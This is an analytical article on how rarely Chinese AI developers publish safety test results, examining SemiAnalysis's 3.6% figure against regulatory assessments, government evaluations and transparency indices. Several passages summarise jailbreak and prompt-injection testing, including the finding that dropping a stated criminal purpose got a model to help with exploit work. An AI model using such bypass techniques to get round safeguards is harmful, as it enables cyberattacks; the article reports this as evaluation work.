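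Outsiders could check the 31 matches fairly quickly if SemiAnalysis published its list with a link to each document. The 813 are harder to check, because someone would have to search again for results that may not exist. A thorough search of a random sample could find nothing even if SemiAnalysis had missed some results. For example, if it had missed results for 22 of the 813, the true total would be 53 rather than 31, but a random sample of 100 would include none of those 22 about one time in twenty.

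## When the results were published

SemiAnalysis found that nine releases, or 1.1% of the list, had a published safety result on or before launch day. It reported this figure separately because a result can help people decide whether to use a model only if it is public when they decide. Later results can still warn people who have not yet adopted the model and prompt others to add a filter, but by then a business may have built a product on it.

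The at-launch figure is also a better measure of how developers behave. Outsiders can rarely test a model before its release, so nearly all the results available that early must come from the company that made it.

According to Antipov, another 16 releases got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The median covers only models that eventually got a result, so it does not show how long a user should expect to wait. Of the 848 releases with no known result at launch, 16 got one later, or 22 if every other matched result was also late. A user who waited for a developer's safety results before adopting a model would have waited in vain about 97 or 98 times out of 100.

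### The six releases with no reported timing

The nine and the 16 add up to 25, but SemiAnalysis matched results to 31 releases. Neither Antipov nor China Economic Review explains the other six. *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, gives the totals of 31 and nine but not the 16.

Perhaps SemiAnalysis could not date six of the documents. A company can add a table of safety scores to a web page months after a launch without marking the change, so a researcher in 2026 may be unable to tell when it was added. The uncertain date could instead be the model's release date, especially for an old closed model. Both explanations are guesses, and the published accounts do not confirm either.

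If all six results were available at launch, the at-launch total would be 15 releases, or 1.8%. If all six were late, the total would stay at nine, but the median delay could differ from 42 days.

### How results come to be late

Many Chinese developers release a model first and finish the technical report afterwards. Three models with safety results in their reports are examples. They may be among the 16, but the news accounts do not name any of the late releases.

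| Model | Release | Report with safety results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | 4 August 2022 | 5 October 2022 | 62 days |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B Chat | 29 November 2023 | 5 January 2024 | 37 days |
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | 28 July 2025 at the latest | 17 days at most |

DeepSeek LLM 67B Chat was an early chat model from DeepSeek. Its report has a full section on safety, with results from the company's own questions and from Do-Not-Answer, a public set of requests that a responsible model should decline. The report came out after people first downloaded the model in November 2023, though the section would have been just as informative then.

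Delays like these seem more likely to come from the time it takes to write a long paper than from an attempt to hide bad news. That only partly excuses them, because developers usually have mathematics and programming benchmark scores ready on launch day and could publish a short table of safety scores alongside them.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 with a paper that had no section of safety results. The paper did report that R1 answered 63.7% of questions correctly on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 68.0% for DeepSeek's earlier model V3. DeepSeek attributed the drop mainly to R1 refusing some questions after safety training, and wrote that R1 would have scored above 70% without that training.

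DeepSeek published much fuller results with a revised paper in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, 240 days after the release. The paper has a short statement on ethics and safety, and the results are in a supplementary file. DeepSeek tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on its own questions, in many languages and with jailbreaks. It judged the model's built-in safety to be moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and better when a separate system screened the conversations. That system does not come with the weights. DeepSeek also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability could make such plans more workable.

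By then R1 was no longer DeepSeek's current model. The company had updated it in May and replaced it with V3.1 in its own app in August. DeepSeek also could not have published all of the results when it launched R1 in January, because some of them compare R1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out five weeks later.

On 4 January 2026, DeepSeek also updated the version of the paper on a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. The paper grew from 22 pages to 86 and now included the safety results. The update came 349 days after R1's release. This matches the longest delay that SemiAnalysis found, so that figure very probably refers to R1, though Antipov does not name the model.

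If so, SemiAnalysis missed the *Nature* version or chose not to use it, and overstated R1's delay by 109 days. The median of 42 days would not change, because 240 days is also well above it. It would be more worrying if the researchers did not search journals and their supplementary files thoroughly, because they may then have dated other results too late or missed them.

R1's delay would be more than 400 days, not 349, if counted from R1-Lite-Preview, the preview of November 2024. SemiAnalysis must therefore have treated the preview as a separate model or left it out.

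SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek documented safety at launch for V3 but not for R1, V3.1 or V4. For R1, this is right if one remark about refusals is too little to count. But that remark gives figures on R1's own behaviour, while the most likely safety result in V3's report is its score as a judge of other models' answers. It would be somewhat hard to justify counting V3 but not R1. Counting R1 would raise the at-launch total from nine releases to ten, or 1.2% of the 857.

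### The nine results available at launch

Four of the nine documents cover behavioural safety, meaning how a model responds to users, according to Antipov. Three test cyberattack or biological capabilities, so at least two of the nine do neither. This is odd because every subject SemiAnalysis accepted seems to fit one of those two categories. V3's score as a judge fits neither, so it could explain one of these documents.

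Antipov names only GLM-5.3, a Zhipu model from August 2026. V3 is very likely another, given what SemiAnalysis reported about DeepSeek. Two Alibaba models are also plausible.

The first is Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Alibaba published its table of harmful responses in a technical report in July 2024, more than five weeks after the model's release, but it had already included the comparison in the June blog post that announced the Qwen2 models. A researcher who read only the report would therefore count an on-time result as late.

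The second is the safer version of Qwen3-4B that Alibaba trained with its Qwen3Guard filter. If this model first became public in the Qwen3Guard report, its safety results were on time by definition. The model is small and demonstrates a training method, so its results would add little to what the public knows about Alibaba's main products.

The other five remain unidentified. Among the candidates, only GLM-5.3 was released with test results for a capability that could cause serious harm.

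### GLM-5.3

SemiAnalysis reported that only one of the 2026 frontier models it tracked, GLM-5.3, had safety documentation at launch. Zhipu announced the model on Friday 14 August. It has 753 billion weights and builds on GLM-5.2, according to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews.

The launch results were mostly about hacking. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), from the same site, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, a harder test of finding and verifying weaknesses, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than twice its predecessor's score. It trailed Anthropic's model on other cybersecurity tests.

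Zhipu also tried the model on working software, with help from two universities and several Chinese security companies. They confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects and rated more than 1,000 of them as medium to high risk. Some were in Android, Windows and macOS, and one was in code about forty years old.

These results are informative, and the field trial is better evidence than a benchmark score of what a skilled team could do with the model. The results also advertised OpenVuln, a service Zhipu launched alongside the model that uses GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in customers' code. Zhipu had no such commercial reason to publish equally detailed results for biological weapons, because a high score there would attract few customers.

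ПРАЙМ reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published tests for all three of cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control (a model acting outside its operators' control). GLM-5.3 must therefore have lacked published tests for at least one of them.

Zhipu also described protections against misuse, including training the model to reject malicious tasks and systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The coverage of the launch gives no figures for how well these protections worked. On 29 September, 46 days after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

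Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that its own safeguards are better. Even so, bias would have to account for much of the success rate of at least 64% before Zhipu's safeguards looked strong. Readers of the August launch material could learn that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding flaws, but they had to take Zhipu's word that attackers would find it hard to misuse.

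Zhipu held back the weights at first and planned to put them on Hugging Face later. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, called this the first case they knew of in which a Chinese laboratory publicly gave safety as a reason for delaying open weights. The hacking results were therefore public before any release of the weights, which Zhipu could not undo, and outsiders had at least some time to object.

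Accounts of the first stage differ. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a *Wired* story that ChinaTechNews reposted, describes a limited release to trusted partners. According to the earlier ChinaTechNews article, the model was already available through Zhipu's subscription for programmers. If any subscriber could use it, the delay limited people's ability to modify the model more than their ability to use it for hacking.

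### Early traces and recent releases

Under the first-appearance rule, even a report that comes out with the official announcement can count as late. On 25 December 2024, DeepSeek uploaded the weights of V3's base model without a description, and some people could already use V3 through DeepSeek's website and paid interface. The announcement and technical report followed on 26 December, so strictly the report was a day late. If V3 is one of the nine, SemiAnalysis either dated it from the announcement or allowed some leeway.

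A day's delay hardly matters to users, but it can move a release out of the at-launch group. A one-week grace period would prevent this. It would add at most eight of the 16 late releases, because the median delay was 42 days and at least half of them waited that long. The at-launch share would still be very low, at no more than 2.0%.

Releases near the end of the list have the opposite problem, because their developers had little time to publish anything after launch. By 15 September, a model released after 4 August 2026 had been out for less than 42 days, the median delay. The news accounts do not say whether SemiAnalysis kept looking for results until it published its article. If it did, these developers had about three more weeks.

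This has little effect on the overall figure. At the list's average pace, the nine companies would have released about 17 models in those last 42 days, or about 50 at three times that pace. If late results remain as rare, even 50 releases would add only one or two to the 31.

It matters more for comparisons between years. There were about three years in which to publish a result for a model from 2023, but only weeks for one from August 2026, so the share for 2026 could look worse even if developers had not changed their habits. A fairer comparison would count only results published within a fixed period after each model's release, such as 90 days, and leave out models released after 17 June 2026. The at-launch figure needs no such adjustment, because later publications cannot change what was available on launch day.

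## Safety tests that the count leaves out

SemiAnalysis found no qualifying result for 826 of the 857 releases, but many of those models have probably had some kind of safety test. Developers run tests without publishing the results, Chinese regulators require an assessment before a chatbot is released to the public, and researchers abroad download open models and test them independently.

### Testing inside the companies

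The nine companies probably ran some safety tests that they didn't publish. DeepSeek reported results on its own safety questions for its 67B chat model in January 2024 and for R1 in 2025. Once a company has written such questions, it can reuse them on each new model with little effort, so DeepSeek may well have private results for V3.1 and V4, though it published none at launch. This is only an inference from DeepSeek's past practice, and the evidence is weaker for companies that have never described a test set of their own.

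Several of the nine have promised to test their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other AI companies committed, among other things, to assess their most capable models for severe risks. In December 2024, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu were among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance, including a promise to test models. Neither set of commitments requires a company to publish a score for each model, so a signatory could meet its commitments and still have most of its releases among the 813. For ten releases, the developers said they had evaluated the model but gave no figures.

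The news accounts by China Economic Review, ПРАЙМ and Antipov include no reply from any of the companies to SemiAnalysis or Reuters. The companies may still have replied, because two of these accounts are short summaries of a Reuters story and could easily have left out a company's comment. A company with good private results could have answered the criticism by publishing them, but it might have seen little to gain from arguing with an American newsletter.

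A private test can still protect users if the developer fixes the problems it reveals. But outsiders can't tell whether a company found a serious problem and fixed it, found one and released the model anyway, or never looked.

### The assessment before registration

Chinese regulators do see some safety results. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must complete a security assessment and register the service if it could influence public opinion. In practice this covers the main chatbots. The procedure has four steps:

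1. The company assesses its service against a technical standard, or hires an outside assessor to do so.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Officials put their own questions to the service.
4. The national office reviews the application. If it approves, the service gets a registration number and a place on a public list.

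TC260, the committee that also wrote the September 2026 framework, published the standard in February 2024. A national standard with much the same content took effect in November 2025. The figures below are from the 2024 version.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
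| The service's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The test questions must cover 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes threats to state power but also terrorism, violence and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights (such as privacy), and unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters most, such as medical ones.

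The requirement in the last row of the table makes it harder for a service to pass by blocking every sensitive subject. The questions that a service should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a chatbot that refused every question about politics would fail. The newsletter ChinaTalk found that the controls on leading Chinese models had limited what the models say without destroying their ability to answer open-ended questions. The system therefore seems to have a real effect on what models say about the subjects it covers.

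TrendForce's *China Reportedly Imposes Mandatory AI Model Reviews on ByteDance, Alibaba, and Others* cites a Financial Times report that officials were testing whether models embodied core socialist values. The regulator had required companies including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to take part. All nine companies in the SemiAnalysis list offer generative AI to the Chinese public, so each has presumably gone through this testing at least once.

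This means that the regulator's files contain refusal rates, one of the six subjects SemiAnalysis accepted, for services from all nine companies. The public lists give details such as each service's name, operator and registration number, but normally no scores. Although China discloses few scores, it is fairly open about which services exist. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, the consultancy Trivium analysed 3,739 generative AI tools in a related public register of algorithms.

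Publishing the scores might not add many matches to the 31. A company registers a service under a name like Doubao, and the model behind that name may change several times, so a score for the service would be hard to match to one dated version. Models that a company only offers for download, and research models that the public never uses as a service, may not need an assessment.

### Rules without dangerous-capability tests

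SemiAnalysis argued that a company can follow every Chinese rule without ever running a dangerous-capability evaluation. According to ПРАЙМ's summary of the argument, the binding rules deal mainly with applications and their effects on users, and don't require frontier developers to assess risks based on what a model can do or to publish such assessments.

The standard supports this reading. It tests whether a service gives acceptable answers, not how far the underlying model could get if told to break into a company's network. Keyword filters can also help a company's service pass, but they are not included with the model's weights if the company later releases them.

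Legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, gives a similar description of the rules in an interview cited by ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Zhang says developers of frontier models have no duty to carry out regular red-teaming, and that the system relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". Companies may therefore tell officials privately about dangerous capabilities, but only if they discover them first.

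A new state benchmark is unlikely to fill this gap. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The benchmark will assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None of those six areas is about hacking ability or biological weapons. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The registration standard has the same number of each, so the centre has probably reused its list.

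Regulators may be starting to pay more attention to capabilities. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July that they were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Officials would need a way to identify those models, and a capability test is an obvious option. But a proposal to restrict exports falls far short of a requirement to test every frontier model before release.

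### The CAICT benchmark

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, has run a separate series of safety tests since April 2024. It works with the AI Industry Alliance, which helps recruit companies. In 2025, Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that only CAICT's had new results every quarter. The developers of the other two had last updated them in December 2023 and January 2024.

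In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle other media, such as images. It used attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads. CAICT did not publicly link the scores to particular companies.

CAICT's tests of July 2025 came closer to what SemiAnalysis was looking for. They covered 15 models from three of the nine companies: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT placed each model in one of four classes.

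| CAICT's class | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 were in the two worst classes. These tests seem to have been about models that write code. Ding first criticized CAICT for narrowing its tests to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but withdrew the criticism after finding these results.

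CAICT anonymises most of its results, so someone choosing between Alibaba's and Zhipu's models learns that two of the 15 models tested are high-risk, but not which two. Anonymous results would fail SemiAnalysis's matching rule even if SemiAnalysis accepted tests by outsiders. If CAICT had named all 15 models, and none was already among the 31 releases with published results, the share would rise from 3.6% to 5.4%.

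Some of CAICT's findings are hard to interpret for other reasons. It reported that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. CAICT also published a more specific, third-party result for a named model. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

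For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. The programme covers coding models, AI agents and smartphones. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can skip the tests.

### Government tests in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, names the models it tests. In 2025 it evaluated several DeepSeek models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In July 2026 it published tests of two newer Chinese models.

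CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers GLM-5.3's predecessor, which Zhipu released with open weights on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own servers and finished the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after release. Developers who published safety results late took a median of 42 days.

CAISI measured hacking ability with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this test to measure their ability rather than their willingness.

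Separate tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve similar work without a stated criminal purpose. An attacker may therefore only need to leave out the reason for the request. On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones.

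CAISI also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to hijack the model while it was working as an agent. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried succeeded. CAISI is part of a government that sees China as a rival in AI, so its conclusions call for some caution, but a report written only to discredit Zhipu would probably have left this result out.

The public knew a good deal about GLM-5.2's safety within weeks of its release, but Zhipu had published almost none of that information. According to CAISI, the company had reported no results of its own on the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

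CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together. They published the first version of their evaluation on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), seven days after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its planned deadline for releasing the weights. This made an outside safety result available before the weight release, which Moonshot could not reverse.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never reached the most serious outcome, being able to run any code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark, compared with CAISI's earlier figure of 21.4%, and does not explain the difference.

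The agencies also had K3 attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no one defending it and contained a deliberate way in, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected companies. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

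This evaluation tests for dangerous capabilities, so it is more informative about serious harm than a single toxicity score, which would have been enough for SemiAnalysis to count a release among the 31 with published safety results.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis published its Safety Index on 1 December 2026, almost eight weeks after the SemiAnalysis article, so the index could not have affected the count. It covers 56 models and uses four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and the company's own set of jailbreaks, AA-Safety-Adversarial.

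The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, and refusing harmful requests counts more toward the score than answering harmless ones. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, including offensive hacking, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preferences, where people disagree about the right response, and privacy, where much depends on context. Political content, by contrast, is central to the Chinese registration standard.

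The two also test different things. Artificial Analysis runs open models on its own machines without a separate safety filter, because a motivated attacker would do the same. It tests closed models through their developers' own services. The Chinese registration assessment covers a company's whole service, including its filters. A model could therefore pass the Chinese assessment comfortably and still do badly in the index, and both results could be accurate.

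### Did SemiAnalysis exclude outside tests?

The news accounts do not make clear whether results published by someone other than the developer counted. The definition that ПРАЙМ quotes requires specific results tied to a named model and does not mention who must publish them. But China Economic Review describes the count as a measure of what developers have "publicly disclosed", which suggests that only their own publications qualified.

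The low total also suggests that SemiAnalysis left out tests by outsiders. Outsiders can test any open model, and they have published results for many of the popular ones, including government tests of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu models and Holistic AI's scores for several others. If SemiAnalysis had searched for all such work and accepted it, the total would probably be well above 31. If SemiAnalysis published its list, readers could check it for GLM-5.2. Zhipu had reported no results for that model on the subjects CAISI tested, so finding it among the 31 would suggest that outside tests did count.

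Excluding outsiders' reports is reasonable if the aim is to measure how open developers are. CAISI did not need Zhipu's help to test GLM-5.2, and Zhipu deserves no credit for a report that it neither wrote nor requested. Counting them would also favour developers whose models are popular and easy to download. If outsiders had published results for 100 of the 826 releases without a qualifying result, the share with any published result would rise from 3.6% to 15.3%, even though no developer had become more open.

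Developers can also supply information that outsiders usually can't. They can test a model before anyone else has it, compare versions with and without safety training, and explain what they changed after a bad result. This information matters even more for closed models, because outsiders can test only the version the company offers through its service, and the company can change that version without notice.

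The exclusion is harder to defend when a developer arranges the outside test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies, credits OpenAI for its work with external testers. Universities and security companies helped Zhipu test GLM-5.3. If one of them had published the results instead of Zhipu, a strict rule about authorship would have penalised Zhipu for using an independent tester.

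A business choosing a model should care whether a good safety test exists, regardless of who ran it, and for this purpose 3.6% is too low. Nobody seems to have calculated what share of the 857 releases have published safety results from any source.

### From "not published" to "hidden"

Some press coverage presented a finding about whether safety results were published as a finding about motives. The table gives the headlines in English. The Reuters wording is reconstructed from the story's web address.

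| Outlet | Date | Headline | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 9 October | China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases, report finds | The count is accurate |
| ПРАЙМ | 9 October | Reuters: Chinese AI giants are hiding the truth about safety tests | The companies have results and deliberately withhold them |
| China Economic Review | 12 October | Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models | The count is accurate |
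| SecurityLab (Antipov) | 12 October | Cheaper, meaner and no snivelling: China threw out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley | China had relevant rules and dropped them to win a race |

The exaggeration appeared on the day Reuters published its story, rather than building up gradually as the story passed between outlets. ПРАЙМ's version, published that same day, attributed the accusation of hiding to Reuters by name, but the Reuters article contains no such accusation. It gives the totals, SemiAnalysis's definition and the argument about Chinese rules in neutral terms.

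Antipov's article is also more careful than its headline, since it acknowledges that developers may have run internal checks. But according to the line under the headline, only nine of the 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch and the rest "did not wait", which makes it sound as though their developers skipped the tests.

The two Russian headlines also imply different things about whether companies ran safety tests. A company can hide results only if it has run the tests, whereas throwing out the safety rules suggests that it didn't run them. China's registration requirements are still in force, and it had never required tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so it had no such rule to throw out.

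## How the figure compares with other measures of disclosure

None of the news coverage reports a comparable count for American developers. China Economic Review names nine companies, all Chinese, and the Russian accounts add no others. At 3.6%, published safety results are rare among Chinese releases, but the coverage doesn't show whether they are rarer there than elsewhere.

The system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish with major models are a poor comparison for the 3.6% figure, because an American list built like SemiAnalysis's would also include many models that people don't usually associate with system cards. OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in five sizes in 2022, and two embedding models in January 2024. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 in three sizes without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and published safety scores for it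 later.

Flagship models would also be hard to count. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published its system card 87 days later, on 8 August, which is about twice the median delay for the late Chinese results. OpenAI also sold developers three dated versions of GPT-4o that year, so strict matching would probably leave at least one without a result.

Some American releases would do much better. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its paper gave toxicity scores for the base and chat versions of all three sizes. That one paper would produce six at-launch matches, compared with nine for all the Chinese companies over almost six years. The American share is probably well above 3.6% and well below 100%, but this is a guess from a handful of examples.

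### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Two regular assessments cover Chinese and American developers together, though neither counts releases. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much each discloses about one flagship model. The project began at Stanford in 2023, and this third edition was the first to include Chinese companies. It scored Alibaba on Qwen 3 and DeepSeek on R1. Zhipu did not respond to the team's invitation, and Baidu declined.

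A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. Five of the indicators about the model deal with risks:

- whether the developer lists the risks it considered
- whether it evaluated them before release and published the results at the same time
- whether it published the code and prompts needed to repeat the evaluation
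- whether it names the outsiders who tested the model before release
- whether it names the parties it contracted to evaluate risks

Five more indicators cover mitigations, including whether the developer published evidence that they work. The second indicator in the list is close to SemiAnalysis's at-launch measure, which only 1.1% of the Chinese releases met. A result published a month after launch would count towards the 3.6% but earn no point on that indicator.

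Anthropic scored 46 out of 100, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. DeepSeek came within three points of OpenAI with R1, a model for which SemiAnalysis found no safety documentation at launch. The total is a poor guide to whether a company published safety results, because about 90 of the 100 points have nothing to do with safety evaluation, and a developer can earn some of them by releasing weights or describing a model's design.

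American companies scored slightly higher than the others on average, but Wan and colleagues trace most of the difference to matters such as usage policies. The others also included an Israeli and a French company, so the averages do not directly compare the United States with China. Two American companies, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last with 14 points.

The index also gives some reason to doubt that publishing a result is enough, because companies tended to disclose risk evaluations for their flagship models but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though stricter criteria may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same.

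The team's method is a useful check on SemiAnalysis's. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 89.4% of them. If they had scored at random at the same overall rate, they would have agreed only a little more than half the time.

The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct them. Scores rose by almost ten points on average, mostly because of the companies' responses. The news accounts do not mention SemiAnalysis sending its draft list to the nine developers. Doing so might have moved some releases out of the 813 for which it found nothing.

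Wan and colleagues also tested how much their searches missed. For the six companies that did not submit a report, an AI agent searched the same kinds of sources as the human team. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company, while the humans found information it had missed on eight. For Alibaba, each side found something the other had missed on 16 indicators.

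A careful search by specialists can therefore miss a lot, even for one model. However, 14 of the 16 additional items the agent found for Alibaba concerned distribution and use, where information tends to be scattered. This suggests that SemiAnalysis is less likely to have missed a table in a technical report than a result on an obscure web page.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition, published in July with evidence up to 3 June, covers nine companies, including Alibaba's cloud division, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It has 37 indicators in six domains, from company governance to plans for controlling future AI.

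Risk Assessment, the domain closest to the SemiAnalysis count, concerns tests of each company's current flagship. Three of its six indicators cover the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, its methods for drawing out a model's full ability in those tests, and its human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure whether people can do more harm with a model's help than without it. The other three cover independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report safety flaws.

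Seven experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert gave the companies letter grades against a fixed standard and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Outsiders can read the evidence, but they cannot recalculate a grade from it the way they could a percentage.

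| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, 2026 (overall) | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 (F) | D- | F |
| Zhipu | Not scored | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 (F) | F | D- |

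All three Chinese companies failed Risk Assessment, and the reviewers found little or nothing from them to assess. This is the closest independent support for SemiAnalysis's finding. The reviewers were looking at flagships, so minor models cannot explain the grades. But the French company Mistral also failed, and xAI nearly did, so the problem is not limited to China. Zhipu's grade predates the hacking results it published with GLM-5.3 in August.

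The results differ in the Current Harms domain, where reviewers considered models' scores on outside safety benchmarks, along with matters such as privacy, serious incidents and military use. Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI, and were only one step below OpenAI. A company can evidently publish very little about its own tests and still make models that perform tolerably on outside tests.

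The leading American companies did not get good grades either. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models the institute assessed, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. SemiAnalysis's at-launch figure does not account for such use.

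The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, which is also the main difficulty in interpreting the 813. It tried to reduce the problem with a questionnaire, which Zhipu answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. It also gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, since Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect something else from them.

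### A study of release reports

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used a unit of analysis closer to SemiAnalysis's in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release, and they interviewed developers. They looked for evaluations of social impact, including bias, privacy, environmental effects and the treatment of workers.

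Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously, but only the developer can say authoritatively where its training data came from or what the model cost. In the interviews, developers said such disclosures tended to get low priority unless they helped sell the product or a regulation required them.

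These findings make the low Chinese figure less surprising, because a wide range of developers report little. They do not show how often developers publish nothing, because a sample of release reports leaves out models that never had one. Such models could make up a large part of the 813. The study's topics also overlap only partly with SemiAnalysis's six. For example, a measurement of energy use would count in the study but not in the SemiAnalysis list.

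| Measure | What it counts | What improves the result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis count | 857 releases from nine Chinese companies | At least one safety finding matched to the exact release | The quality of the test, and how many people use the model |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | One flagship from each of 13 companies | Disclosure on 100 points, most of them unrelated to safety tests | Other models, and seven of the nine Chinese companies |
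| AI Safety Index | Nine companies, with risk tests judged on flagships | Experts' approval of testing, safeguards, governance and openness | Smaller models, and six of the nine Chinese companies |
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | 186 release reports and 183 later evaluations | Reported evaluations of social impact | Models released without a report |

The differences in unit matter most for a company like Alibaba, which has 238 entries in the SemiAnalysis list but only one in the Transparency Index. A thorough system card for its next flagship could noticeably improve its index score while barely changing its disclosure rate. Publishing a toxicity score for every small Qwen model would do the opposite.

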